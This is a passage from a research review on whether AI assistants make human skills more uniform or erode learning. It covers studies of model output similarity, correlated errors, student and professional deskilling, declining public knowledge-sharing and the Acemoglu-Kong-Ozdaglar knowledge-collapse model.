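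The best degree of separation probably depends on the skill. Derex and Mesoudi hypothesize that close contact may be critical for skills that are hard to learn, because people need to see them several times and practise under guidance, and that skills people can easily copy and judge may develop faster in a loosely connected population.

Separation also helps only if groups invent things faster than ideas spread between them. Derex and Boyd point out that if invention is slow, even rare contact will spread the first good idea everywhere before anyone has found an alternative. In two of their groups with partial contact, pairs had started on different paths, but the less successful pairs switched to the more successful path as soon as they saw it. Occasional contact can therefore make groups alike if one is well ahead of the others.

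### From sixteen people to a billion

Experiments with small groups are good for studying what individuals do, such as whether they copy the highest scorer or give up a working method to try a new one. These habits probably don't depend much on how many other people there are. The effect of group size is much harder to extrapolate to large populations.

By Henrich's equation, going from 2 learners to 16 raises the gain per generation by 2.1 times the spread, and going from 16 to a billion raises it by another 18 times the spread. The experiments cover only about the first tenth of that total increase. Groups of sixteen did no better than groups of eight, although the equation predicts the same extra gain from every doubling. The game may have been too easy, since Derex and Brand warn that larger groups need harder tasks or they reach the limit before the experiment ends.

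A player in a group of sixteen can see everybody's score, but nobody can look through the work of a billion people, and most real work doesn't come with a score. Someone choosing a canoe to copy has to decide whether speed, capacity or durability matters most, and needs to know something about canoes to judge any of them. In the experiments, the researchers had already decided what counted as success and how to score it.

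A large population may be less likely than a group of six to get stuck on one path. None of the 12 groups with full contact completed both paths, but with so few groups, the true success rate could still be as high as about 20 percent. These groups also had only 72 people in total, too few to reveal rare habits. If one person in a thousand kept working on an unpopular approach, a group of six would almost never include such a person, but a population of a billion would include a million. Their work would help only if others noticed it while it still looked worse than the usual method.

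The tasks were also short, and the participants were mostly students. Folding a paper plane takes five minutes, while becoming a good basket maker may take years, so the experiments provide the weakest evidence about the skills that Henrich's model covers.

The participants also couldn't quit. Derex and Brand note that people in experiments usually have one task they must do, whereas people elsewhere can abandon a difficult skill for an easier one. The researchers fixed the number of learners in all of these experiments, so the results can't show when people stop learning.

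## How similar AI models and their answers are

In these experiments, researchers knew exactly how many people each participant could learn from, but nobody knows this number for chatbot users. A user's effective number of sources depends on how many people use the same assistant, how much one assistant's answers vary, and how much different assistants' answers overlap. There is some evidence on each of these, but little of it concerns people learning a skill.

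### How many assistants people use

Estimates of ChatGPT's market share vary widely. *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it had over 81 percent of the 76 billion web and app sessions on six chatbots in September 2026. Three months earlier, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reported that its share had dropped below 50 percent as it lost ground to Google's Gemini. ChatGPT can hardly have gained thirty points in three months, so the two figures must measure different things.

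*ChatGPT représente désormais 95 % du trafic envoyé par les IA aux sites* (Loupia, 2026) reports that 95% of people who followed a link from an AI assistant to a website in August came from ChatGPT. Fewer than 3% came from Gemini, although Google says Gemini has a billion monthly users. Differences in how often each assistant offers links probably explain much of the gap.

ChatGPT's share also depends on the subject. The data blog locaihost_data (2026) analysed 2,429 large websites in *Which AI chatbot does each industry depend on?* and found that ChatGPT sent 83.5 percent of the AI visitors to the typical university site, but only 39.6 percent to the typical news site. Anthropic's Claude did relatively well at software sites.

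The effective number of assistants is calculated from the chance that two random users share one, the same method used for weavers. Most of the rivals' shares are missing, so the lower end of each range below assumes one rival has all the remaining use, and the upper end assumes five rivals split it equally.

| Measure (2026) | ChatGPT's share | Effective number of assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions on six chatbots, September (EconoTimes) | 81% | 1.4–1.5 |
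| Market share, June (Hale) | just under 50% | 2.0–3.3 |
| Visits from AI to all websites, August (Loupia) | 95% | 1.1 |
| Visits from AI to a typical university site (locaihost_data) | 83.5% | 1.4 |
| Visits from AI to news sites (locaihost_data) | 39.6% | 1.9–4.4 |

These numbers are all small, and the one for university sites, the closest to formal study, is below two. But none of them measures learning, because a visitor to a university site may be a student looking up a lecture or an applicant checking a deadline.

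*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much chatbot use involves learning. It sorted about 26,000 open-ended questions that people asked GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. About 24 percent asked for an explanation of a concept, and almost as many were about developing a skill, though a question could count as both. It excluded questions with a single right answer, which probably include a lot of homework.

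It is also hard to say how much learning has moved from search engines to AI. Southern (2026) writes in *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* that the latest usage report can no longer reliably compare the two.

### How often models repeat themselves and each other

To see how much a model's answers vary, Jiang and colleagues put 100 open-ended questions to more than 70 models, 50 times each. They used a program to turn each answer into numbers representing its meaning, then scored how similar each pair of answers was, with 1 as a perfect match. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same question was above 0.8.

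Answers from different models scored 0.71 to 0.82 for similarity on average. Two versions of Qwen, a Chinese model, wrote word-for-word the same motto for a social media page. When the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most of the answers compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

A similarity score of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Answers to unrelated questions score only 0.1 to 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same question will share a topic and much of their vocabulary. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. These pairs typically scored about 0.7, and 20 to 32 percent scored above 0.8. The original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three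 times as often, so some of the similarity is real, but much of it comes from answering the same question.

Schaeffer and colleagues also disputed a second measure. Jiang and colleagues had found that the 50 most similar answers to each question came from about eight of the 25 models on average. The number would have been about 22 if the models were interchangeable and one if they had nothing in common, so the models are alike but not interchangeable.

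The critics didn't dispute how often the river comes up. They collected 750 new metaphors for time from 15 models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and 80.5 percent of them mentioned a river. Among the answers that gave only one metaphor, the share was 85 percent. If two people each received one of those answers, both would get a river about 72 percent of the time, so for this question the 15 models offer about as much variety as 1.4 equally common metaphors. By the critics' own measure, which gives more weight to rare answers, the figure is 1.9.

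The models may give similar answers because they are reproducing a human habit. Answers about time were among the least varied across the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, and people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. The researchers tried to collect human answers for comparison, but left them out because they suspected that an AI had written most of them.

### Compared with people

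A comparison with people exists for one-word answers. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts, such as to name a tree, a tool or a fruit, and repeated each prompt eight times. When asked for a tree, the models answered "oak" 95 percent of the time. When asked to pick any word, they answered "serendipity" 46 percent of the time. The test counts exact matches, so the objection about similarity scores doesn't apply.

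For 20 of the categories, Parikh compared the models' answers with lists that American undergraduates wrote around 2004. For trees, only 31 percent of the students put oak first. On average, the most common answer made up 69 percent of the models' answers and 36 percent of the students' first answers. In the 14 categories with full data, with each model given one vote, the models' votes were as varied as 2.2 equally common answers would be, and the students' were as varied as 8.9.

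The earlier calculation of effective population assumed that no two models teach the same thing. That is far from true here, because 105 models together offered hardly more variety than two models that always disagree.

The comparison is limited because the students wrote lists, whereas each model gave one word in a blank conversation, without the personal details that real users supply. People who share a background can also be very predictable, and in one category the students were more alike than the models. When asked for a country, 66 percent of the students named the United States, while the models' answers were spread across Japan, France, Canada and others.

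Users can get more variety by asking differently, but only up to a point, and those who ask for something unusual may get the same answer as many others who do. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, a statistical measure of the variety in wording and meaning almost tripled. But the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, they named 12 different fruits instead of 4, but 44 percent of the answers were "durian".

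### Factual claims

The variety of information in longer answers matters more for learning. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) had 27 models write about 155 topics in response to 200 differently worded requests, and split the answers into 70 million separate claims. They calculated the effective number of different claims per topic, both for the models' answers and for the top 40 Google results.

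Newer versions gave more varied answers in every model family except Qwen. GPT-5, the most varied model, produced an effective 2,621 claims per topic, compared with 3,110 for the web pages. Models gave more varied answers when they could draw on web pages, and larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones. The researchers also compared the answers on eight countries' own topics with Wikipedia. For five of the countries, the models covered the content of the English pages significantly better than that of the local-language pages. An answer with many different claims may therefore still omit a regional method described only in the local language.

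The gap between AI and search may be smaller in practice, because few people read 40 web pages on a topic, and most who read only the first two or three results will read the same ones. None of these studies compared AI users with people who share a textbook or a search engine, so they can't show that AI makes learners more alike than those sources do.

### Making the same mistakes

Asking a second teacher can reveal the first one's mistake only if the second doesn't make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. On one set of 14,042 four-option questions, they did so 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. On a harder set, mostly with ten options, the rate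 was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. If people move to the most accurate models, they may end up with ones that make the same mistakes.

The comparison with chance assumes that all the wrong options are equally tempting. But exam writers try to include a wrong answer that looks right, and pupils who had never met would often choose the same one. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) allowed for this in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* by estimating how difficult each option was. Most of the excess agreement then disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

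The correction can also hide real similarity. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models didn't seem especially similar, because questions they all got wrong looked difficult. The similarity showed up once the researchers added more varied models for comparison. For the first set of questions, they couldn't tell whether the models were independent or so similar that the method couldn't detect it.

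Learners who check an answer by asking other AI models may get the same mistake again. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Models that answered wrongly picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a student who took the majority answer from all 15 would have been right on only 84.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for a student who used only the best model.

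### Why the models are alike

Developers first train a chatbot to predict an enormous amount of text, much of it the same public text their competitors use. They then tune it on instructions paired with good answers, and finally train it to give answers that people, or other programs, rate highly. Many researchers have blamed this last stage, called preference training, for making models alike.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, compared open models after each stage of tuning and found that their answers were already very similar after instruction tuning, with preference training adding only a little more similarity. They then tried to change a model's favourite metaphors by adding new ones to its instruction examples. After one example that compared time to a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river in 48 percent of its answers and never learned the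 sandwich metaphor. It took five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor to make the model use it, but one copy of a metaphor it already favoured made that metaphor more common. They concluded that the similarity comes from the first stage of training and that instruction tuning brings it out.

Parikh's results mostly agree. Instruction tuning moved the models furthest towards the common answers, but even the untuned models ranked the most popular answer first in 56 to 68 percent of categories, compared with 17 percent by chance. That answer was also the most frequent one in ordinary text in only 14 of the 96 categories, so the models weren't just choosing the most common word. Why models settle on answers like oak or serendipity remains unexplained.

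Later training can still change how much a model's answers vary. Parikh tested two versions of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that shared the same first stage of training. One gave the same answer all eight times in 35 categories, and the other did so in only 7. Parikh also cites earlier studies in which preference training reduced variety, so the effect of preference training may depend on how developers do it.

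Models can also resemble each other because one learned from another. In distillation, developers train a model on a stronger model's output. DeepSeek trained one of the versions in Parikh's test this way, using answers from its own reasoning model. Models related like this may count as little more than one source, even if they have different brand names.

Outsiders can't easily trace this ancestry from the answers alone. Parikh found that models from the same family shared unusual answers more often than chance would predict, but none of the 5,460 pairs of models stood out on its own. Answers to 96 short prompts are too little evidence to show whether one company's model descends from another's.

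### When people use the answers

Users can edit, ignore or argue with an answer, so similar models don't necessarily lead to similar work. But in a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, described in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), some writers received story ideas from a language model. Readers rated their stories as more creative individually, but the stories were more alike as a set.

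*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) summarises two other experiments that found the same pattern. In one, essays by different people were less varied when they wrote with a model's help. In the other, people who brainstormed with a model each felt more productive but converged as a group. An individual has good reason to accept this help, and only someone who reads everyone's work can see the loss of variety.

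The evidence from published writing is less consistent. According to *SlopBench* (2026), a study of 880,000 texts by Sourati and colleagues found that writing assistants made the complexity of people's writing less varied and individual authors harder to recognise. But *SlopBench* itself found that every model's writing was more varied than the human writing it was compared with.

Kosch and colleagues analysed 14,262 papers published since 1982 at CHI, a large conference on how people use computers. Their vocabulary has become more varied in recent years. Starting in 2021, before ChatGPT, papers shared more phrases, but this returned to its historical level by 2026. Words typical of AI writing peaked around 2024 and then faded. *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts* reports a similar pattern in millions of abstracts from a website where researchers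 post their papers. Signs of AI style rose sharply from 2023, yet vocabulary grew faster than earlier trends predicted.

This is good evidence against a simple loss of variety in scientific language, but a large vocabulary doesn't rule out convergence. The most common words in the same abstracts changed faster, as would happen if many authors took up the same new words at once. The decline of typical AI words is also hard to interpret. Some dropped sharply after people learned to recognise them, but writers may have deleted those words and kept the rest of the AI's text.

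People who build on each other's AI-assisted work also tend to converge. Youngblood, Nusz and Simon (2026), in *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions*, studied 130,882 images from online events where people repeatedly remixed each other's pictures with AI tools. Over time the images became simpler and drifted towards common themes, such as steampunk scenes. Images were more novel when people combined dissimilar ones, and very slightly more novel in events with more participants. Chains of people who build on each other's work also converge without AI, and every participant here used it, so the study can't show how much of the drift the tools caused.

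### Similar wording, different methods

Almost all of this evidence concerns wording or pictures, which can be alike even when people's methods differ. For example, villagers could describe their baskets in identical sentences and still weave them in ten different ways, and the variety of weaving methods is what matters for the craft's survival.

Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, comes closest to measuring how similar people's methods are. He collected 61,565 programs that people submitted between 2019 and mid-2026 to 285 contests on Kaggle, a website where programmers compete to solve the same data problem. He measured the similarity of the programs' text separately from the similarity of their approaches to the problem.

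Programmers often set an arbitrary starting number, called a seed, so that they can repeat a random process exactly. Many used 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. About two fifths of the programs with a seed used 42 when ChatGPT came out, and 92 percent did by May 2026. The rest of the programs' text also became more alike, especially the variable names and the routines for loading and plotting data. But the approaches and the choice of learning algorithms stayed as varied as before. The pattern was the same among people who had been competing since before ChatGPT, so newcomers didn't cause it.

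Burtch suggests that people kept control of the choices they cared about and left the rest to the AI, which filled in the same defaults for everyone. If this is right, methods stay varied only as long as people choose them themselves. A contestant who asks an AI for a good way to solve the problem, instead of for help with a method she has already picked, lets the AI make the choice that kept the programs different. The data contain a hint of this, since approaches were slightly more alike in contests where the share of programs that seemed to be AI-written was ten percentage points higher. That effect was about half as large as the effect on wording.

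Kaggle is also an unusually favourable case for diversity, because contestants win by outperforming everyone else and so have a reason to try different approaches. A person writing a routine report or fixing a leaking tap has no such reason.

A few studies suggest that an assistant's influence can last beyond the text it helps to write. Kosch and colleagues describe an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote with an assistant that favoured one side of a debate. The assistant shifted both what they wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards. Another study found that words that AI models use unusually often were becoming more common in unscripted academic conversation on podcasts. Speakers had apparently learned those words, either from a model or from each other.

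Opinions and vocabulary are not skills, and none of these studies compared the unaided work of people who had learned with AI and people who had learned without it. Kaggle keeps a public record of how thousands of people solved the same problem. Most crafts and professions have nothing like it, so researchers would have no earlier record for judging whether their methods were becoming more alike.

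## Whether AI users keep learning and sharing what they learn

Researchers have tested how much people learn with AI, but nobody has yet shown whether those people end up with more similar skills. AI could reduce the number of learners if people stop acquiring a skill because a model does the work for them, or if they keep learning but stop sharing what they find out. Either change would lower Henrich's N, which counts only people whose results later learners can see and compare.

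### Practising with AI, then working alone

Researchers measure what people have learned with AI by testing them without it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) did this at a large high school in Turkey in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute maths sessions. Some practised with ordinary ChatGPT, some with a version that gave hints but no answers, and some without AI.

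KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that pupils with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48 percent more practice problems than pupils without AI, but scored 17 percent lower on a later test. Pupils with a version that gave hints solved 127 percent more practice problems and did about as well on the test as pupils without AI. With both versions, then, solving more practice problems was not a sign of having learned more.

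*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes randomised experiments in which 1,222 people worked on arithmetic or reading comprehension. People who lost access to AI after using it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. Giving up may matter more than the lower scores, because when people abandon a skill, fewer people are left learning it.

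Adults learning at work can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers, more than half with at least seven years of experience, to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar code library. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, which ran the study, reports average scores of 50 percent for the AI group and 67 percent for the others, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group wasn't significantly faster either, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

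Shen and Tamkin identified six ways of using the assistant from the screen recordings. People who asked for explanations, or asked only about concepts, averaged between 65 and 86 percent, while people who left the coding or the debugging to the AI averaged between 24 and 39 percent. But the AI group had only 26 people, so each average comes from about four of them. They also chose their own approach, so the better learners may have asked better questions.

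### Thirty months of homework

These experiments lasted hours, while most skills take years to learn. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 secondary-school pupils in one Chinese county for up to 30 months. It compared the change in pupils' marks after they started using AI with the change among pupils who never used it.

Six months after pupils started using AI, their homework marks were 18 percent higher and the average assignment took them 45 minutes instead of 64. Their marks in monthly exams, which they took without AI, were 20 percent lower. Marks fell by 24 percent in the high school entrance exam and 18 percent in the college entrance exam. These losses took about two years to develop fully, so a short experiment would have missed most of them.

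The losses were concentrated among the 81 percent of AI users who finished their homework unusually fast and still got high marks on it, which suggests the AI was doing the work. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users got similar exam marks. High achievers lost more than other pupils. If that also happens outside school, it would be especially bad in Henrich's model, where a skill's progress depends on the few learners who surpass their teacher.

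The study has two weaknesses. Pupils chose when to start using AI, so some may have turned to it because they were already losing interest in school. Pupils also reported their own start dates, although teachers had asked them to check the registration dates in their apps. The estimated loss from five months of AI use shrank from about 25 percent in early 2023 to about 16 percent by June 2025, so pupils or teachers may have been adapting.

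In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in ten years of records from an online maths platform. After generative AI arrived, students spent less time on problems and learned less. The researchers inferred AI use from the records rather than observing it directly.

### Where AI tutoring helped

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) describes a trial in which ordinary chatbots improved learning. In it, 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. On a test straight afterwards, students who had been free to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent. A week later, on another test without AI, they were still 3.9 points ahead. They also wrote better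 essays without help, and the essays they had written with AI were no more alike than the other students' essays.

These results probably differ from the Chinese ones because the students used their time differently. Both groups of undergraduates spent about equally long on the task. Of the AI users whose chats the researchers classified, 61 percent had worked with the AI without asking it to do the work. Only 9 percent had mostly let it do the work, and their essays were no longer better a week later. In China, AI users cut their homework time by almost a third. The undergraduate results show what AI can do when people don't use it to save time, but the Chinese results show that many people do when they can.

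Tutoring programs that make students do the work have also produced gains. *Five Recent AI Tutoring Studies* describes a university course in which students improved twice as much with an AI tutor as in ordinary lessons, but the tutor's designers had spent months writing instructions that limited it to small hints. Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* reports that pupils who had worked with LearnLM, an AI tutor under human supervision, solved 66 percent of problems on later, harder topics, compared with 61 percent for pupils with a human tutor alone and 56 percent for pupils who got fixed hints.

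*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tutoring with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils practising fractions. The best results came from combining an AI tutor with a rule that pupils who made a mistake had to get three questions in a row right before moving on. FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor* reports that these pupils scored about 3 percentage points higher a week later than pupils who used conventional software. The gain was mainly on the easiest questions, which were the most like those they had practised.

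Many students ignore an optional tutor. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, studied Khanmigo, an AI tutor for school maths, over two years and found gains similar to those from the same practice software without AI. Half of the students messaged the tutor on at most a third of the days they practised, and most of their messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

The National Education Policy Center reports that a journal has retracted a 2025 analysis of 51 studies, which found large benefits from ChatGPT, because of discrepancies in the analysis. Some of the much more optimistic numbers readers may have seen come from that paper. The remaining evidence suggests that AI can teach well, but that many people will use it to avoid learning unless someone gives them a reason not to.

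### People who already have the skill

Experts could also lose a skill they have stopped practising. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced an AI system that points out possible growths during colonoscopies. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in examinations done without the AI, the doctors found adenomas (growths that can become cancer) in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before the system arrived and 22.4 percent in the three months after. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so the AI may not have caused the fall.

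Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they had a similar system. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
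| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once the researchers allowed for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after losing the AI than before they had it. The results for experienced doctors make a fall as large as the Polish one unlikely, but a smaller fall is possible. The results for the inexperienced doctors are less certain, because three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies after losing the AI.

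*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes aviation as the best-established case of deskilling. Pilots who rely on automation keep most of their manual skill but become worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. If AI has the same effect elsewhere, people will lose judgement before they lose technique, and the loss may go unnoticed in ordinary work until something goes wrong.

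### How many learners a skill can lose

Most of these studies measured how much less people learned, not how many stopped learning. In Henrich's equation, the copying loss increases when everyone learns less well, and the number of learners falls when people quit. Either change can leave too few learners to maintain a skill.

Suppose 3,000 specialists are learning the skill from the earlier worked example, which needs about 1,670 learners. If 60 percent of them leave the work to AI and stop learning, 1,200 remain and the skill declines. A skill with two billion learners could lose 90 percent of them and still improve quickly:

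| Learners at first | Share who stop | Learners left | Change per generation before | Change per generation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 40% | 1,800 | +0.58 | +0.07 |
| 3,000 | 60% | 1,200 | +0.58 | −0.33 |
| 2 billion | 90% | 200 million | +13.99 | +11.69 |

The widely practised skill loses 2.3 times the spread in each generation, while the specialist skill loses only 0.9 times the spread. The specialist skill still declines because its margin was small. The skills most at risk are therefore difficult ones with few learners.

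This conclusion is weaker in the version of the model where a skill gets harder to copy as it improves and eventually reaches a plateau. There, a 60 percent loss in a small field and a 90 percent loss in a huge one each lower the plateau by about 11 percent. Small fields are still more exposed, but neither skill disappears.

Worse learning could endanger the specialists' skill even if nobody quit. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the AI group scored 0.74 standard deviations lower. If every specialist learner's skill were lower by that much and the spread stayed the same, the number of learners needed would rise from 1,670 to about 4,300. An improvement of 0.21 standard deviations, which Contractor and Reyes measured after a week, would lower it to about 1,280. These numbers are only illustrations, because a quiz after half an hour of practice is a poor guide to a craft that takes years to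 learn. But they show that the way people use AI can matter as much as how many of them give up the skill.

The equation also treats all learners as interchangeable. If the people who quit would never have been outstanding, their leaving does little harm to the skill. But Contractor and Reyes mention a study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. If a profession kept its experts but stopped training beginners, the damage would not show until the experts retired.

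### Questions that people no longer ask in public

A programmer who solves a problem learns from it, and posting the solution lets others learn too. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, depended on people sharing solutions this way. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, cite del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that the number of questions on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites and with regions that had restricted access. The decline has continued since.

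The answers already on the site are as useful as they were, and programmers still have problems to solve, but they now solve more of them in private. Wikipedia may face a similar decline. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) cites evidence that people read and write fewer Wikipedia articles on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute.

Kallel and El Louadi point out that the same reasoning may have moved to private chats, company websites and developers' training data. Some of it could reach other people through a later model, but they wouldn't see who had solved the problem or be able to argue with the solution. To tell whether knowledge is disappearing or moving, researchers would need data from private channels as well as public ones.

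Even if people's discoveries reach AI models, the models may not return them to everyone in a useful form. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which an AI system learns from people's beliefs while people learn from the system. If the system updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves what people know. Systems that learn from local or specialised data do improve people's knowledge, and replacing them with one global system makes people worse informed about at least one subject.

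### Models that learn from models

If people publish less of their own writing and more AI-written text is published, that text will make up a growing share of the data used to train later models. That raises the risk of model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated in 2024 by training models repeatedly on their own output.

Developers can avoid repeating this procedure by keeping text written before AI and adding new human writing to it. In Gilestro's simulations, a little fresh data was enough to stop the overall loss of variety, though rare items did much better when that data covered their topic.

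New human writing therefore matters most for small fields. Old text can't contain techniques invented later, and if the 1,200 remaining specialists ask their questions in private, there will be little new writing about their field, even if people write a lot about more popular subjects.

Kallel and El Louadi treat model collapse as only an analogy for what might happen to human knowledge. They argue that models lose content through a statistical effect, while people's contributions depend on incentives and institutions. But the two processes could reinforce each other, since incentives determine how much new human writing models have to learn from.

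### The knowledge-collapse model

Henrich's equation takes the number of learners as an input, so it can't explain why people would stop learning. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar start from people's reasons for making an effort. They distinguish general knowledge, such as how diseases work, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. They assume that a good decision requires both, and that knowing the case is useless without the general knowledge.

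People who work on a problem learn about their own case and add a little to everyone's general knowledge. A software engineer who tracks down a rare fault gets her system running again but gains little from writing up the solution, which would help many others. In the model, people ignore this benefit to others when they decide how hard to work. When AI gives them advice about their own case, they make less effort and so add less to general knowledge.

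General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. The model measures the stock of general knowledge by its precision, X, and the stock in the next period, X′, follows from:

**1/X′ = 1/(X + λIe) + Σ²**

Here I is the number of people who share what they learn, e is how much effort each makes, λ is how much each unit of effort adds, and Σ² is how fast the world changes. Since the equation multiplies I by e, halving everyone's effort has the same effect as halving the number of people. Unlike in Henrich's model, every small contribution counts, even if nobody surpasses the best expert.

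Whether AI users keep learning and sharing what they learn depends on how sharply they cut their effort when the reward for it falls. Economists call this the elasticity of effort. At an elasticity of 4, halving the reward reduces effort to a sixteenth.

An elasticity of 4 is also the model's tipping point. Suppose the stock of general knowledge is already small and falls to a quarter of its size. The reward for effort halves, because advice about a particular case is less useful to people who understand less. The effort needed to maintain the smaller stock falls to a sixteenth. If the elasticity is below 4, people still make more than enough effort, and the stock recovers. If it is above 4, they make too little, so the stock shrinks further and the reward falls again, until no general knowledge is left.

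With an elasticity above 4, a society with enough general knowledge can still maintain it, but the more accurate AI becomes, the more knowledge the society needs to start with. Above a certain accuracy, AI causes general knowledge to collapse no matter how much the society starts with. Welfare can therefore rise as AI improves and later fall. The researchers suggest limiting AI's accuracy, which according to the MIT Stone Center would start with a temporary moratorium to let general knowledge recover.

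They also suggest helping people share more of what they learn, which always improves welfare in the model. But the accuracy a society can tolerate grows only with the logarithm of the number of people who share, so each doubling of that number raises the tolerable accuracy by about the same amount, as in Henrich's model.

### What the critics dispute

Social media posts soon claimed the paper had proved that AI would destroy human knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi reply that the result depends on an elasticity that the paper doesn't measure. They expect the elasticity to vary by occupation, because doctors and engineers have licences and reputations to protect, while people in other jobs may have little reason to keep making an effort.

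The studies of students give only a rough idea of the elasticity. In China, AI users cut their homework time by about 30 percent, but the elasticity can't be calculated from this because nobody knows how much AI reduced the reward for doing homework. An elasticity above 4 would mean an extreme response. Kallel and El Louadi propose comparing organisations that adopt AI at different times and measuring what their members contribute publicly.

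Even if the elasticity is low, the model predicts that general knowledge shrinks as AI improves, though without a sudden collapse, and that welfare approaches zero if the AI's advice becomes perfect. This strange prediction follows from assuming that AI never adds to general knowledge itself.

Kallel and El Louadi rightly consider this the model's most vulnerable assumption. AlphaFold's protein structure predictions are general knowledge that any biologist can use. AI could also help people turn private solutions into public documents. Acemoglu and colleagues examine a version in which AI creates some general knowledge, and report that their main conclusions hold as long as AI can't fully replace human effort. But the worst outcome in that version is a low level of knowledge instead of none, and that level depends on how much AI can discover.

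The essayist Hollis Robbins makes a different criticism in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*. Everyone in the model is the same age and has the same motives, so it leaves out older specialists who keep knowledge alive because they care about their apprentices or their reputation. Even a few such people would prevent knowledge from falling to zero. Robbins is right about the model, but people become specialists by spending years on ordinary cases. If beginners leave those cases to AI, there may be no one to take over from today's specialists.

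### When nobody needs the skill

Someone might accept all this evidence and still see no problem, because if AI does a job reliably, people can spend the time they once spent learning it on something else. Few people mind that engineers can no longer use slide rules. Kallel and El Louadi add that people have long feared new tools for thinking, and that writing, printing and calculators didn't bring the decline critics predicted. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, for example, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful.

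These precedents don't show that the old skills survived. Socrates may well have been right that people who could write would memorise less. They got by because they could look up what they no longer remembered. The same could be true of many skills that people now leave to AI.

Kallel and El Louadi think AI might differ from earlier tools because it replaces reasoning itself. Calculators already replace some reasoning, so the difference may be how much AI can replace. For example, a chatbot can also decide what to calculate, which a student with a calculator still has to do.

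A lost skill still matters if people need it to check the machine. Shen and Tamkin's AI group fell furthest behind the others at finding errors in code, which is a skill programmers need when an AI writes the program. Pilots have a similar problem when the automation fails. In both cases people may need the skill only rarely, and they get little practice at it.

Not learning a skill can also matter if other skills build on it. A pupil who never learns to build an argument may struggle in later subjects that require it, and Strömberg and colleagues suggest that this could be why the exam losses grew over time. Someone can reasonably decide that she doesn't need essays for their own sake and still miss what writing them would have taught her.

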